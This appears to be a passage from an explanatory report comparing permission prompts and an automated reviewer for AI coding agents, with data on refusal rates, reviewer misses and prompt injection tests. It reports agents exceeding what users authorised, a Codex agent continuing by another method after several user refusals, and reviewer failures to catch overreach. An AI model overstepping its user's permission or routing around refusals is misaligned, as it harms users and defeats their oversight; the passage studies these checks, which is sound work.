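The first-time gate stops more harmful actions than the gate that always asks if *q*, the share of harmful actions that look new, is above about 0.29. At 60%, it stops 102, about twice as many. But this comparison assumes the worst case for the gate that always asks. If that gate's users refused at the experiment's overall rate of 13.6%, the first-time gate would stop more only if at least 80% of harmful actions looked new.

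Showing fewer prompts may also help attention less than this suggests, because people in longer sessions had been working longer as well as seeing more prompts. In Yan's study, one group saw a prompt for every action, 18 in total. In another group, the model decided when to ask, and people saw 10 prompts, including prompts for all seven overreach actions. This group approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action, so there was no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

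Fatigue is only part of the problem, because even at the early-session rate, 83 of every 100 dangerous commands went ahead. A gate that kept every user as alert as those testers were at the start would still let most dangerous commands through, unless its prompts were also much clearer.

A direct test would give two groups the same long series of tasks, with one group seeing a prompt for every action and the other only for each new kind of action. The researchers would plant harmful actions of both new and familiar kinds at random points. They could then measure *q* and *c* together, and count the harmful actions of familiar kinds that a first-time gate lets through without a prompt.

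### Letting a model answer instead

The low refusal rates are the main argument for an automated reviewer. A model does not get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment its results stayed the same however long the session lasted. Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and for every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

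The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve something, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain injected instructions. A quick check, tuned to err on the side of blocking, clears most actions. If the check flags an action, the reviewer reasons about it more carefully before deciding. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

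In tests of an earlier version, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The 17% figure is uncertain because the sample is small. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so careful human review had caught actions that the reviewer might miss.

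In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a request to tidy up some proposed code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. An earlier approval of a similar action could also mislead the reviewer. Determining how much an earlier permission covers is therefore difficult for the reviewer, as it is with a fingerprint.

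Evidence from real use also favours the reviewer, but less clearly. Anthropic studied sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who prefer manual approval may be doing riskier work.

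In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models with the reviewer on. With it off, an average of 0.09% succeeded. The models resisted almost every attack without the reviewer, so the test gives little evidence of how well the reviewer works. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time in Codex's unrestricted mode and 5.8% of the time with Codex's equivalent automated reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version.

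The objections concern transparency and control more than accuracy. Michael and Roesner found that commercial products often make users choose between constant prompts and a model whose decisions they cannot easily inspect. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done and 56.1% wanted finer control over its permissions. One of their interviewees had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different method. The interviewee could not tell whether this method respected the earlier refusals. Users could have the same doubt when an automated reviewer tells the agent to find another way, and they may not see the reviewer's refusal.

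Some of this depends on product design. Claude Code lets users and organisations read the reviewer's default rules, add their own, and ban certain actions. A product could also log every decision and the rule behind it.

Other decisions depend on what the user wants, and a more accurate model would not settle them. In Yan's study, the model asked about all seven overreach actions and three necessary ones. Blocking all ten would have prevented the overreach but left the user without a ride to the airport. When participants decided instead, they let almost half of the overreach through. Half of the participants agreed to the $12 travel insurance, and some may have wanted it.
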